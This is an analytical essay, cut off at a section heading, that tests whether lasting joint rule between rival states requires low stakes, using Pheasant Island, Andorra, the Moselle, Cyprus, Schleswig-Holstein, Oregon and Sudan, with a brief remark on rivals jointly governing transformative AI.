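# Low stakes as a condition for lasting joint rule between rivals

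## What is joint rule between rivals, and what makes its stakes low?

France and Spain share Pheasant Island, which covers less than a hectare in the river Bidasoa. Their joint rule is usually dated to the Treaty of the Pyrenees in 1659, and each country administers the island for about half of every year. The arrangement survived wars between the two countries during the reign of Louis XIV, after the French Revolution and under Napoleon. Rivals have seldom sustained similar joint rule over something they both badly wanted.

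Joint rule means that two or more powers (the co-rulers) hold authority over the same thing (the prize) without dividing it between them. A natural explanation for why joint rule of Pheasant Island has lasted so long is that the island was never worth a quarrel. The general claim is that joint rule lasts only where the prize is small relative to the power of the co-rulers. Smallness is a necessary condition but not a sufficient one, so rivals may still refuse to share a tiny prize. Botswana and Namibia both wanted Kasikili/Sedudu, an uninhabited sandbar in the Chobe River, but instead of sharing it they took the dispute to the International Court of Justice, which awarded the sandbar to Botswana in 1999. A prize that rivals wanted very much but still ruled together for a long time would refute the claim.

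The answer matters for prizes much larger than islands, such as transformative AI. This is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Its value might grow very fast, and it might make whoever holds it stronger, so a rule drawn from river islands may not apply to rival states that tried to govern it together.

### Condominium and its neighbours

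International lawyers call joint rule by states over one territory a condominium. Samuels (2008), in *Condominium Arrangements in International Practice*, defines it as the joint exercise of sovereignty over a territory by two or more states, each of which must accept that the territory belongs to them jointly. Sovereignty here means final authority over a place, including the right to keep outsiders out. British and American troops both occupied the San Juan Islands, off the north-west coast of the United States, from 1860 to 1872, but Samuels does not count this as a condominium because neither force had any power to govern the inhabitants.

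Samuels also does not use the term "condominium" when several states govern land that belongs to someone else, as the Allies did in Germany after 1945. Lawyers call that a coimperium, and the states involved are caretakers who expect to leave. Samuels thinks some true condominiums failed because their co-rulers behaved the same way.

Andorra is a co-principality, a separate state whose two princes, the Bishop of Urgell in Catalonia and the French head of state, are joint heads of state. Their joint lordship goes back to 1278, and Andorra kept both princes when it became fully independent with its 1993 constitution. Samuels does not count it as a condominium in the strict sense because Spain never acquired the bishop's rights, so one co-ruler was a state and the other a clergyman. This also makes Andorra a slightly awkward example of joint rule between rivals, since France's partner there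 has never formally been Spain.

Other settlements resemble joint rule. Under partition, the sides divide the territory and each has sole authority over its own part. Under rotation, they take turns governing the whole. Under joint development, they set aside the question of title and share what a resource yields, such as the oil under a disputed seabed. Real arrangements mix these. On Pheasant Island, sovereignty is joint and administration rotates. In 1865 Austria and Prussia kept joint sovereignty over Schleswig and Holstein, two duchies they had taken from Denmark. Prussia administered Schleswig, and Austria administered Holstein.

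Joint rule can also exist in law but not in practice. Sudan was legally a condominium of Britain and Egypt from the late 1890s to the mid-1950s, and both flags flew there. But Britain controlled the administration and the army throughout, and London had instructed its consul-general to tell Egypt's leaders that it expected Egypt to follow its advice on Sudan. Sudan is therefore poor evidence about whether two powers can rule together.

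### The legal verdict

The condominium has a poor reputation among lawyers. James Schneider wrote in an encyclopedia entry, which Samuels quotes and disputes, that it never became more than "an emergency or temporary solution or a measure of last resort". Hersch Lauterpacht, a leading international lawyer of the twentieth century, thought that a condominium might be practicable only between states on cooperative terms, and that such states would find something simpler first. He also held that nothing in legal theory rules out a permanent condominium. Today about fifteen places could be called condominiums, though several of these cases are doubtful. Most are lakes, rivers, bays or dams, and Samuels observes that states sharing water usually need to agree on little beyond access and resources.

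The cases on land had very unequal lives:

| Territory | Co-rulers | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schleswig and Holstein | Austria, Prussia | 1864–1866 | Prussia defeated Austria and took both |
| Samoa (strictly a joint protectorate) | Germany, Britain, United States | 1889–1899 | The powers dissolved it after failing to settle a feud over the succession |
| Sakhalin | Russia, Japan | 1855–1875 | Japan ceded its share by treaty |
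| Canton and Enderbury | Britain, United States | 1939–1979 | The atolls became part of Kiribati |
| New Hebrides | Britain, France | 1906–1980 | The islands became independent as Vanuatu |
| Moresnet | Prussia, the Netherlands (from 1830 Belgium) | 1816–1919 | Germany annexed it in 1915; the Treaty of Versailles gave it to Belgium |

Samuels concludes that condominiums on a common border have generally been shorter-lived than distant colonial ones, because border crossings, currency and citizenship cause more friction when the co-rulers are neighbors. The dates only weakly support this. Moresnet, a zinc-mining district between its two co-rulers, outlasted the distant New Hebrides by 29 years, and Andorra, Samuels's own example of a short-lived border condominium, lasted seven centuries.

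Samuels defends the condominium more broadly, arguing that it has been blamed for failures that had other causes. Some of the failed arrangements were not condominiums, and others had careless founders. Most importantly, governments have turned to joint rule only after everything else had failed, and at a time when they thought sovereignty could not be divided. The sixteenth-century French theorist Jean Bodin had argued that a ruler who holds power from another is not sovereign. Samuels thinks this attitude has weakened, and points to the European Union, whose members have handed over powers that earlier states would have guarded.

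If states turn to a condominium only as a last resort, after negotiation has failed, the historical sample consists largely of bad disputes, and a high failure rate among them is weak evidence about how condominiums would do elsewhere. The same bias affects the claim that low stakes help joint rule last. Rivals will usually agree to share valuable territory only when neither can take it all, so joint rule there starts under strain. Worthless territory may stay under joint rule because nobody has bothered to change the arrangement. Comparing the two groups will therefore tend to exaggerate any effect that the territory's value has on how long joint rule lasts.

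Samuels allows that one might discount the frontier streams that Prussia and the Netherlands agreed to share in 1816, because little was at stake. He answers with the Gulf of Fonseca, a Pacific bay with valuable fish and minerals, whose waters El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua hold jointly. The gulf is a fair counterexample to the idea that states share only things of little value, although its condominium came from court rulings in 1917 and 1992 rather than an agreement among the three states.

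### Two meanings of "low stakes"

"Small beside the co-rulers' power" can mean two different things. One is low prize value, meaning that the prize is worth little to a co-ruler compared with the co-ruler's other resources and the cost of fighting. The same prize can have a low value for one co-ruler and a high value for the other, as when a fishery matters little to a large state but is a livelihood for its small neighbour.

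The other is a low power effect. The power effect is how much holding the prize raises a co-ruler's chance of winning a later conflict. A valuable prize often has a high power effect, because territory that produces wealth also pays for soldiers, but it doesn't have to. Imagine two kingdoms that share a famous vineyard and split the income evenly. The vineyard has a high prize value but a low power effect, because it adds the same amount to both treasuries. Even a kingdom that took all of it would gain only some extra revenue.

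Now suppose the two kingdoms share a bare mountain pass on the road between their capitals. It yields summer grazing worth 1 unit a year, but sole possession of it would raise either kingdom's chance of winning the next war from 50 to 60 per cent. If that war would decide who holds provinces worth 1,000 units, sole possession of the pass is worth about 100 units to either kingdom, a hundred times the annual grazing. The pass is therefore negligible as a source of revenue but important militarily, and a treaty that left both kingdoms free to garrison it would make both of them nervous.

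Real passes like this are not hard to find. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gives the Golan Heights as an example of territory whose transfer could greatly increase one side's later bargaining leverage. His 1996 conference draft, *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, is about such prizes, and its title is a fair definition of them.

If Andorra, Pheasant Island and the Moselle, the river that Germany and Luxembourg hold in common, turn out to offer little wealth and little power, their lasting joint rule fits equally well with the view that rivals cannot share wealth and the view that they cannot share sources of power. Only a prize that offers much of one and little of the other can distinguish between the two views.

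### The commitment problem

A power effect can be dangerous even when both co-rulers would rather keep the peace. Fearon starts from the fact that war is costly, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of the spoils a war would produce. Some settlement that both prefer to war should therefore nearly always exist, and a theory of war has to explain why the parties sometimes fail to reach it. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to fighting but one cannot be trusted to keep it once it has grown stronger.

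Fearon's example is the Winter War of 1939. The Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad in a European war. The islands themselves mattered little to Finland, and losing them would have done far less harm than a war. But they would have strengthened the Soviet Union, which could then have made further demands that Finland would have been less able to refuse. Stalin could have promised not to, but no higher authority could hold him to that promise, and the Finns had just watched what he did in the Baltic states. Finland refused, and the two countries fought a war that Fearon thinks both clearly wished to avoid. He says only that the missing commitment may have caused or contributed to the war, and he notes that each side's secrecy about its intentions and strength also made a settlement harder.

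A commitment problem can arise even when neither side is growing, if a sudden grab would gain enough. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to. Meeting every day for years does not solve the problem, because repeated meetings usually support cooperation through the threat of punishing a cheat next time, and here the victim would be dead. Fearon doubts that states have often been in quite this position. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, he does not find them reasoning that someone was bound to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages shrink the range of workable deals and so make other causes of war more dangerous. Co-rulers should still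 recognise the gunslingers' situation, since each already has officials, and perhaps police or soldiers, in place on the thing that the other fears losing. Formal bargaining models can address how large a prize must be before one side tries to seize it.

This account of why sharing fails competes with the lawyers' view that sovereignty is indivisible. If the lawyers are right, Samuels has reason for hope, since ideas about sovereignty do change. Fearon is sceptical that indivisibility causes war, because states can compensate each other with side-payments or take turns, as France and Spain do on Pheasant Island. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that supposedly indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. On that view, a more relaxed attitude to sovereignty would remove one obstacle to joint rule but not the main one, because a state willing to share may still have good reason to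 doubt that its partner will go on sharing.

### How to tell whether joint rule has lasted

The number of years that joint rule lasts is a poor measure by itself, because long joint rule between friends is weak evidence about rivals. Britain and the United States shared control of Canton and Enderbury, two Pacific atolls, for forty years without trouble, but they were allies for nearly all of that time.

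A better test is whether the arrangement survived a shock. A war between the co-rulers is one such shock, because it removes the goodwill that Lauterpacht thought indispensable and gives each side an excuse to seize the whole. A change in the value of the prize, up or down, is another, because terms that suited both parties when they signed may later suit only one. Joint rule over Moresnet lasted 103 years and continued after the zinc ran out, although Prussia took a more aggressive line towards it from about 1900. But it ended within a year of Germany's invasion of Belgium in 1914. Pheasant Island has a better record in war, but its value has hardly changed in three and a half centuries, so it offers no evidence on what a sudden rise in value would do.

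How joint rule ends also matters. Austria and Prussia acquired Schleswig and Holstein together, but two years later Prussia took Austria's share in a war, which was a clear breakdown of joint rule. Britain and France gave up the New Hebrides together when the islands became independent. Their 74 years of joint rule there count in its favour, with the reservation that neither had to accept losing the territory to the other.

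## How little were Andorra, Pheasant Island and the Moselle worth to those who shared them?

Andorra, Pheasant Island and the Moselle are the usual examples of lasting joint rule. None has brought its co-rulers much money. Their military value is harder to judge, and the popular histories of Andorra and Pheasant Island leave out facts that make the two cases weaker evidence. Cyprus, which the Byzantine Empire and the Caliphate shared from 688, should be counted with them. It was a large island with taxpayers and harbours, and its co-rulers were at war for most of that period.

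### Andorra

Andorra is a group of high valleys in the eastern Pyrenees, covering 468 square kilometres. A count of Urgell gave the valleys to the bishops of Urgell in 988. The bishops needed armed protection and turned to a local noble family, whose rights passed by marriage to the counts of Foix, powerful lords from the French side of the mountains. The bishops and the counts then quarrelled over the valleys for almost a century.

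They settled the quarrel on 8 September 1278 with a *pariatge*, a medieval contract under which two lords held one territory as equals. The historian Villaró, in a lecture reported in Alto's *Historian* (2025), describes it as an arbitration ruling that followed peace agreements the previous August between the count and King Peter the Great of Aragon. Under it, the lords collected tribute in alternate years, and each named a representative, called a *viguier*, to administer justice. Neither could make war inside Andorra, although each could raise soldiers there. A second agreement, in 1288, stopped either lord from building a fortress without the other's consent. The valleys therefore gave their lords a few recruits but no stronghold, which kept the power effect low.

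Andorra's tribute began as a real tax but became ceremonial. In 1278 the bishop could take up to 4,000 sous (a medieval coin) in the years when it was his turn to collect, while the count's levy had no ceiling. By the late twentieth century the usual figures were 960 francs for the French co-prince and 460 pesetas for the bishop. In 1990, 960 francs was worth less than 200 US dollars, under a billionth of what the French state spent that year. The bishop also received food. Mundo's *Open a Company in Andorra, The Only Co-Principality in the World*, a business website and a weak source for history, mentions six hams. Andorra stopped paying when it adopted its constitution in 1993.

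The count's share passed to the French Crown when the Count of Foix became King Henry IV of France in 1589, and to the French state after the Revolution. The bishop, whom the pope appoints, kept his own share. Josep-Lluís Serrano Pentinat became bishop, and therefore co-prince, on 31 May 2025. He shares the office with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and Andorrans elect neither of them.

Since 1589, then, one co-ruler has had a large army and the other none, yet France generally left the valleys alone. In the peace of 1659 it took the nearby Catalan counties of Roussillon and Conflent, but the negotiators did not propose any change to Andorra's sovereignty (Capdevila i Subirana, 2017, *Historia del deslinde de la frontera hispano-francesa*).

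Joint rule was interrupted during those seven centuries, however. The Crown of Aragon briefly annexed Andorra in 1396. In 1793 the French revolutionary government refused the tribute as a feudal relic and gave up its share, which Napoleon took back in 1806. Archontology's *Andorra* records a decree of January 1812 by which he attached Andorra to Catalonia, which his army was occupying. The old arrangement returned after French control of Catalonia collapsed in 1814. Napoleon took Andorra as a by-product of taking Catalonia, which suggests that Andorra's small value protected it only while its larger neighbours were safe.

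The co-princes have made few joint decisions. Samuels dates Andorra's representative assembly, the Council of the Land, to 1419, and the inhabitants ran most of their own affairs. The 1993 constitution formalised this, giving the co-princes equal powers but mainly the role of arbitrating and moderating the work of the elected institutions. Each holds the office personally, so France's half now formally belongs to its president.

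Andorra has also become much more valuable. Becat's *Andorre XIXe-XXe s* describes a herding society that coordinated the use of its mountain land until economic change made the system unworkable. Shops, skiing and low taxes have since made the country rich, and its population has risen from about 5,000 in the early twentieth century to more than 80,000. Joint rule survived this because the wealth went to Andorrans, and what the co-princes stood to gain hardly changed. Andorra therefore does not show that joint rule can survive a sharp rise in the territory's value to its co-rulers.

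### Pheasant Island

Pheasant Island is uninhabited and covers 6,820 square metres, slightly less than a football pitch. Basque Country Tourism's *Pheasant Island* gives 2,000 square metres, and El Marplatense's *Isla de los Faisanes* gives 3,000. There is also confusion about which island it is. According to *Ile de la Conférence*, an online note that draws on a study by Jacques Descheemaeker, the name once belonged to a larger island nearby that is now an industrial estate in the French town of Hendaye.

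Pheasant Island yields no income and costs both states little. Visitors may land only on rare open days. Gardeners from Hendaye in France and Irun in Spain look after it, and naval staff from both countries check on it every few days.

Nakatani's *世界唯一の「交代式」コンドミニウムとしての会議島* (2022), a Japanese study of Pheasant Island's legal status, dates the condominium to the boundary treaty that France and Spain signed at Bayonne on 2 December 1856. The usual claim that they have ruled the island jointly since the Treaty of the Pyrenees in 1659 is doubtful. The two crowns negotiated and signed that treaty on the island, which they divided in half for the talks. But only two of its 124 articles dealt with the frontier, as Capdevila i Subirana points out, and a joint commission did not mark the line on the ground until 1853–1868.

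The negotiators of that treaty first discussed the island in 1854, and only because people were digging so much gravel around it that it might have disappeared under the river. A French draft of 1855 made it the undivided property of both countries, and another in January 1856 gave each country half. The final text returned to undivided ownership, in recognition of the historical memories the two nations shared there, and the governments agreed to split the cost of protecting the island. One article provided that it would "continue" to belong to both, so the negotiators evidently thought the countries already shared it in some way. They may have done so by custom since 1659, but the terms were vague enough for France to propose two quite different versions within a year.

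The 1856 treaty gave both states authority over the island at the same time. In May 1877 the Spanish authorities detained five young men from Hendaye who had landed on the empty island without permission. France demanded their release and complained that the treaty had left open which courts should try offenders. Spain suggested taking turns, as the two countries already did in enforcing the river's salmon fishing rules. The talks lapsed and resumed in 1899, and an agreement of 27 March 1901, almost 24 years after the arrests, introduced the six-month turns. Under it, according to *Basque Fact of the Week* (2022), the country in charge polices the island, but French and Spanish suspects go before their own national courts.

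Dating the condominium to 1856 rather than 1659 weakens Pheasant Island as evidence. France and Spain fought each other repeatedly between 1659 and 1823, including in the wars of Louis XIV, the Revolution and Napoleon, but those wars tested at most a custom of sharing the island. The two countries have not been at war since 1856, so the condominium itself has never been tested by a war between its co-rulers. It came closest from 1940 to 1944, when German troops held the French bank and Spain stayed out of the war.

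Joint rule of Pheasant Island has lasted because hardly anything depends on the island, not just because it is small. The Local suggests that perhaps nobody could be bothered to argue over it, or that both sides found a neutral spot on the border handy. But rivals do fight over small pieces of land. Nakatani mentions Zhenbao, or Damansky, an island of 0.74 square kilometres in the Ussuri river, where Chinese and Soviet troops fought in March 1969. It has about a hundred times the area of Pheasant Island, but it is still tiny for a conflict between two nuclear powers. Tort-Kocho, a road that links a Tajik exclave to the rest of Tajikistan through Kyrgyz territory, was a source of contention during deadly border clashes in 2021. In March 2025 the two countries made the ten-metre roadbed and a narrow strip beside it neutral.

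### The Moselle

The Moselle condominium began as a rule for drawing a border. In a treaty of 26 June 1816, Prussia and the Netherlands agreed to hold their frontier rivers in common. The Dutch king was also Grand Duke of Luxembourg, so the rule covered the Moselle and two tributaries, the Sauer and the Our, where they separated Luxembourg from Prussia. Germany and Luxembourg inherited the arrangement and confirmed it in a 1984 border treaty. They share the water, the bridges, about fifteen river islands and the tip of another near Schengen, none of which belongs to either country alone.

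A commonly quoted area for the condominium, 0.723 square kilometres, cannot be right. The Moselle alone follows the border for about 36 kilometres, so that area would make it only 20 metres wide, but it is more than 100 metres wide for much of that distance. An area ten times as large would fit the dimensions of the three rivers, so somebody probably misplaced a decimal point.

The shared rivers are worth much more than Pheasant Island. France, Germany and Luxembourg agreed in 1956 to deepen the Moselle for large barges, and the new waterway opened in 1964. The Our feeds a large pumped-storage power station at Vianden in Luxembourg. But most of this value comes from using the water, which each state can do from its own bank. Sole ownership would add little unless the owner shut the other side out. That would hurt Luxembourg far more than Germany, because the Moselle is Luxembourg's only route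 to the sea by barge.

Germany has occupied Luxembourg twice since 1816, neither time because of the Moselle. In 1914 German troops marched in on their way to France, and they left the grand duchess and her government in place until they withdrew in 1918. In 1940 they invaded again, and in 1942 Germany annexed the country in all but name. Joint rule of the river lapsed until Luxembourg regained its independence. After the war, Luxembourg took a small piece of German land near Vianden and gave most of it back under a 1959 treaty.

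The Luxembourg crisis of 1867 best shows how little the river mattered. France tried to buy Luxembourg from the Dutch king and came close to war with Prussia, which had a garrison in Luxembourg's fortress. The powers settled the crisis by making the country neutral and dismantling the fortress. The fortress mattered greatly to the balance of power, and the great powers could not leave it as it was. The frontier rivers hardly affected that balance, and they stayed shared throughout.

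### Cyprus

Cyprus covers about 9,250 square kilometres and lies within easy reach of both Syria and Asia Minor. Arab forces first attacked it in 649, after the Byzantines had used their navy to recapture Alexandria for a time, because the governor of Syria wanted to protect the new Arab conquests from attack by sea. Chroniclers put the Arab fleet at 1,700 ships. A second invasion followed in about 654. In 688 (some historians prefer 686), Emperor Justinian II and Caliph Abd al-Malik agreed to split the island's taxes equally, with neither side occupying it.

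The arrangement lasted until 965, or 277 years, rather than the 300 that popular accounts give. The two empires were at war on the mainland for much of that time, and the conflict reached Cyprus too. Within about three years of the treaty, Justinian moved much of the population to a site near Cyzicus in Asia Minor, which deprived the Caliph of his share of their taxes until they returned. Around 747 a Byzantine fleet destroyed an Arab fleet in a Cypriot harbour. In 806 ships of Caliph Harun al-Rashid raided the island and reportedly carried off 16,000 people. In about 875 Emperor Basil I abolished the arrangement and made Cyprus a Byzantine province, but an Arab invasion in 882 forced him to restore it.

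The Caliphate and Byzantium repeatedly broke the terms of their joint rule over Cyprus, but they went back to sharing each time. The revenue they shared was small compared with their other income. Medieval chroniclers put the tribute that the Caliphate took from Cyprus under an earlier settlement at 7,200 gold coins a year, with the same amount going to Constantinople. Modern estimates of Byzantine state revenue in the eighth century are around two million such coins. If the treaty of 688 brought in similar sums, each half was worth about a third of 1 per cent of the emperor's income, and a smaller share of the caliph's much larger revenue. These figures are rough, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of ten for Cyprus to have been a major source of money for either side.

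Cyprus mattered more as a naval base. A fleet there could threaten the coasts of Syria, Egypt and Asia Minor, and after the Byzantines under Nikephoros II Phokas took full control in 965, they used it in their reconquest of the nearby mainland. So Cyprus offered relatively little wealth but a good deal of power. If a territory's effect on power were enough by itself to ruin joint rule, the arrangement should have ended much earlier. It lasted partly because neither side had troops permanently in place who could take over, and partly because a seizure was hard to make permanent when the rival fleet could come back, as Basil found. Joint rule ended once the Byzantines were strong enough at sea to keep the island.

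The treaty of 688 also allows a nearly controlled comparison. Besides sharing Cyprus, the two rulers agreed to split the taxes of Armenia and Iberia, a kingdom in what is now eastern Georgia. War resumed within a few years, and by the early eighth century the Caliphate had made Armenia one of its own provinces. The two empires kept sharing the island but soon stopped sharing a large territory on their land frontier. Armenia had more taxpayers, and an army could march into it and stay, so it is unclear whether the sharing ended because Armenia was worth more or because it was easier to seize.

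### The four compared

| | Andorra | Pheasant Island | Moselle, Sauer and Our | Cyprus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 468 km² | 0.00682 km² | roughly 7 km² (estimate) | about 9,250 km² |
| People | about 5,000 in the early 1900s, over 80,000 now | none | none | no reliable count |
| Income, as a share of each co-ruler's | France: under a billionth by 1990; bishop: a few coins and some food | none | almost nothing from ownership itself | Byzantium: perhaps 0.4%; Caliphate: less |
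| Use in war | a few recruits, no fortress | none | slight | naval base |
| Years of joint rule | 1278 to now, with gaps | 1856 to now, possibly a custom from 1659 | 1816 to now, lapsed in the 1940s | 688–965, with gaps |

The co-rulers' income from all four was tiny by their own standards. That fits the claim that joint rule needs low stakes but doesn't prove it, because the table includes only cases that lasted and leaves out all the small territories that rivals fought over or divided. The low incomes do mean that Andorra and Pheasant Island cannot be used, as they sometimes are, to prove that rivals can share something important.

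These places varied more in military value than in income, and the co-rulers tended to treat the militarily valuable ones more roughly. They raided Cyprus, moved its people and twice took the whole island. Napoleon absorbed Andorra as part of a campaign in Catalonia. The rivers and Pheasant Island lost their joint status only when one of the co-rulers ceased to exist, as in the 1940s.

### Other reasons they might have lasted

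Perkins (2014), in *Edification from the Andorran Model*, asks why Andorra has remained a condominium for more than eight centuries, and he is optimistic about using the model in current land disputes. His count must start before 1278, which was only 736 years before he wrote, perhaps with an oath of 1095 in which a bishop and a local lord declared that they held Andorra together. If joint rule lasted mainly because Andorra was worth little to those who shared it, the model will not help with Jerusalem or Kashmir, for which Samuels has suggested a condominium.

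Andorra's two lords may have kept it as a buffer, land that each wanted mainly to deny the other. This explanation fits Cyprus well and Andorra fairly well. It is compatible with the low-stakes explanation, because a buffer is worth little to its holder but would be a nuisance in a rival's hands. The buffer explanation also correctly predicts that sharing should stop when one side grows strong enough not to fear the other, as France did in Catalonia in 1812 and Byzantium did at sea in 965. It does not explain Pheasant Island, which could not have served as a buffer.

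One side's lack of an army may matter more than the low stakes. The Bishop of Urgell could not seize France's share of Andorra, and Luxembourg could not take Germany's share of the river. Joint rule therefore needed restraint only from the stronger co-ruler, which had little to fear from its partner. Fearon's commitment problem is much weaker when only one side can cheat and would gain little from it.

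Maastricht supports this explanation but fits the low-stakes one poorly. The prince-bishops of Liège shared the city for some five centuries, first with the dukes of Brabant and then, from 1632, with the Dutch Republic. It was a valuable possession, a fortified town on a major river that armies besieged repeatedly. But Liège was weak, and after 1632 the Dutch held the garrison, so they could leave Liège its rights in the city without endangering their military control. Joint rule ended when French troops captured Maastricht in 1794. A valuable territory can thus stay under joint rule for a very long time if one co-ruler already controls the part of it that confers power. This arrangement resembles the one in Sudan, where Britain controlled the army and Egypt had a flag, and whether it still counts as joint rule is debatable.

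Local self-government helped too, at least where there were inhabitants, because it left the rulers fewer joint decisions to quarrel over. Andorra's council left the co-princes with few decisions to take together, and in Cyprus the archbishop and the local notables seem to have handled most daily affairs. Soler Parício, in *De la consuetud a l'estat de dret*, studies why Andorra kept its customary institutions and had no constitution until the end of the twentieth century. Samuels thinks that in the New Hebrides, distance from the co-rulers left the islanders more room to govern themselves. However, self-government may depend on low stakes. If the Andorran valleys had contained a silver mine, the count and the bishop would probably have taken more interest in how the council ran them.

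Habit is the least satisfying explanation, because it predicts that any arrangement will last once it is old. It partly explains Pheasant Island, where the negotiators of 1856 appealed to shared historical memories and the handover ceremony now attracts more attention than the land does. It also helps explain why people restored Andorra's old arrangement after 1814 instead of inventing a new one. It explains much less about Cyprus. The two empires that split the island's taxes had different faiths, raided each other almost every year, and had no sentimental reason to keep sharing. They continued because neither could hold the island alone, and half of a small revenue was better than another expedition.

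## What happened when the shared prize was valuable, or when its value changed?

In the summer of 1865 Prussia shared the frontier rivers with Luxembourg, the zinc district of Moresnet with Belgium, and the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein with Austria. A year later it had taken the duchies in a war. Moresnet stayed under joint rule until 1915, and Germany and Luxembourg still share the rivers. The duchies were worth far more to Prussia than the rivers or the zinc, so the outcome fits the low-stakes claim.

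Other powers have also shared large prizes, including the Oregon Country, Sudan and occupied Germany. None of these stayed under real joint rule once it mattered a great deal to both sides, but only joint rule of the duchies ended in a war between the co-rulers. Moresnet fits the claim less well than it first seems to.

### Schleswig and Holstein

Austria and Prussia won Schleswig, Holstein and the small duchy of Lauenburg from Denmark in 1864. Together they had about a million inhabitants and covered roughly twice the area of Cyprus. The duchies would have added about 5 per cent to Prussia's population or 3 per cent to Austria's, which made them a moderate prize for two great powers.

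The duchies could add far more to Prussia's power than to Austria's. Kiel, on the Baltic coast of Holstein, was one of the best natural harbours in the region, and Prussia was building a navy. A canal across Holstein would also let warships pass between the Baltic and the North Sea without sailing round Denmark. Austria lay hundreds of kilometres away and could do little with the duchies except keep them out of Prussian hands.

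The co-rulers disagreed from the start about what the duchies should become. Austria came to favour a new German state under the Duke of Augustenburg, who had a hereditary claim. Bismarck, who led the Prussian government, wanted to annex the duchies, or at least to leave any duke without his own army or navy. In March 1865 Prussia moved its Baltic naval station to Kiel without waiting for Austria's consent.

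Austria and Prussia patched up the quarrel at Gastein in August 1865. They kept joint sovereignty but divided the administration, and Prussia bought Austria's share of Lauenburg outright. Austria was to govern Holstein, but Prussia obtained command of Kiel harbour, two military roads through the duchy and the right to build the canal. These gave Prussia most of what made Holstein useful in war. Talks about selling the rest of Austria's share failed.

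Samuels thinks this design could work only between states that trusted each other, because neither could easily monitor what the other did in its own duchy. The Austrian governor of Holstein soon allowed a public meeting in support of the Duke of Augustenburg, and Bismarck protested. On 1 June 1866 Austria asked the German Confederation to decide the duchies' future. Prussia called this a breach of their promise to settle the matter together and marched into Holstein, where the much smaller Austrian force withdrew without fighting. A wider war began within days. Prussia won in seven weeks, and Austria gave up its rights to the duchies in the peace treaty that August.

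The duchies were a cause of the war but probably not the main one. Austria and Prussia were competing for the leadership of Germany, and Prussia had allied with Italy against Austria in April, two months before it entered Holstein. They might well have fought even without the duchies. Joint rule gave them a series of grievances and put their troops in neighbouring territories, which made it a poor way to hold something valuable during a larger contest. Samuels also says that their shared conservative ideology helped the arrangement, which lasted less than two years.

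### The Oregon Country

Britain and the United States both claimed the Oregon Country, more than a million square kilometres of land that ran from the Rocky Mountains to the Pacific between California and Russian Alaska. In 1818 the negotiators could not agree on a border, so they left the land "free and open" to the people of both countries for ten years. The phrase is quoted in BC Genesis' *Oregon Territory, or Columbia District*, part of an online archive on colonial British Columbia.

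This was a limited form of joint rule. Neither state accepted the other as co-owner, and each had authority only over its own people. Most inhabitants belonged to Indigenous nations that neither state governed.

For two decades the main prize was fur, and the British Hudson's Bay Company took most of it. EBSCO's *United States Acquires Oregon Territory* explains that the two governments renewed the arrangement in 1827 without prejudice to either side's claims. They also added a clause that let either of them leave on a year's notice. William Huskisson, who negotiated for Britain, thought the region mattered little to his country, and Congress repeatedly declined to pass bills for colonising it. The governments disagreed about the land between the Columbia River and the 49th parallel, because it included Puget Sound and the Americans wanted a deep-water port on the Pacific, but neither side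 thought the matter urgent.

American settlers made the dispute over Oregon urgent. Between 700 and 1,000 of them arrived by wagon in 1843, and more came each year. The Hudson's Bay Company had brought in about a hundred settlers in 1841, too few to match the American arrivals. By the 1840s, according to the Oregon Encyclopedia, Britain stood to lose the company's position, the ports of Puget Sound and navigation on the Columbia. The United States had to deal with a provisional government that settlers had set up without legal authority in 1843, which grew more important as migrants arrived.

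Oregon was becoming more valuable to the United States, while the decline of the fur trade was making it less valuable to Britain. American settlers were also shifting the local balance of power. Senator John C. Calhoun recommended "wise and masterly inactivity", meaning that the United States should wait and let migration settle the boundary. Britain faced a slow version of Fearon's commitment problem. Even a friendly American government could not have credibly promised to keep its citizens from moving west, so Britain's claim was likely to weaken each year it waited.

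James Polk won the presidency in 1844 for a party that claimed the whole of Oregon. At his request, Congress agreed in April 1846 to give the year's notice needed to end joint occupation. Britain had sent warships to the coast, and the American minister in London reported that Britain was ready to commission about thirty more ships of the line. Neither government wanted war. Polk was close to war with Mexico, and the British foreign secretary, Lord Aberdeen, did not think the region worth a war with a major trading partner. In June they divided Oregon at the 49th parallel, with all of Vancouver Island going to Britain.

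Joint rule in Oregon ended after 28 years because the territory became more valuable, but it ended in partition rather than seizure. Partition was easy because the two sides had been discussing roughly the same dividing line since 1818, and because the territory's value rose more for the United States, so Britain had less reason to resist. But they drew the sea boundary so vaguely that both could claim the San Juan Islands. They occupied the islands jointly until 1872, when the German emperor, as arbitrator, awarded them to the United States.

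### Sudan

Sudan was valuable to both Britain and Egypt throughout their joint rule. It covered about 2.5 million square kilometres, and the Nile, on which nearly all Egyptian farming depends, runs through it. Britain wanted to keep France and other powers away from the upper Nile, and from the 1920s it used the river's water for a huge cotton-growing scheme at Gezira. Joint rule still lasted 57 years, from January 1899 until Sudan became independent on 1 January 1956. This is not strong evidence against the low-stakes claim, because Egypt did not really share in governing the country.

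Samuels explains that Britain preferred a condominium to annexation because its claim to Sudan rested on Egypt's. Britain then made sure that Egypt had no power in the arrangement. The first three governors-general were British officers who also commanded the Egyptian army, so even Egypt's soldiers in Sudan took orders from a British general.

Egypt could do little about this, as a crisis in 1924 showed. Assassins in Cairo killed Sir Lee Stack, governor-general of Sudan and commander of the Egyptian army, and Britain responded by ordering Egyptian army units out of Sudan. A treaty in 1936 allowed some Egyptian troops to return. In 1951 Egypt repudiated the condominium and proclaimed its king the ruler of Sudan, but Britain went on governing as before. After Egyptian officers overthrew the king in 1952, the new government agreed with Britain to let the Sudanese decide their own future. It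 hoped they would choose union with Egypt, but their parliament chose independence.

Egypt cared a great deal about Sudan and never came to accept the condominium. It lasted because Egypt was too weak to change it and Britain, which was strong enough, already had control. As in Maastricht, the weaker side kept its legal share, but Egypt's share gave it little influence over the Nile or anything else.

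### Occupied Germany

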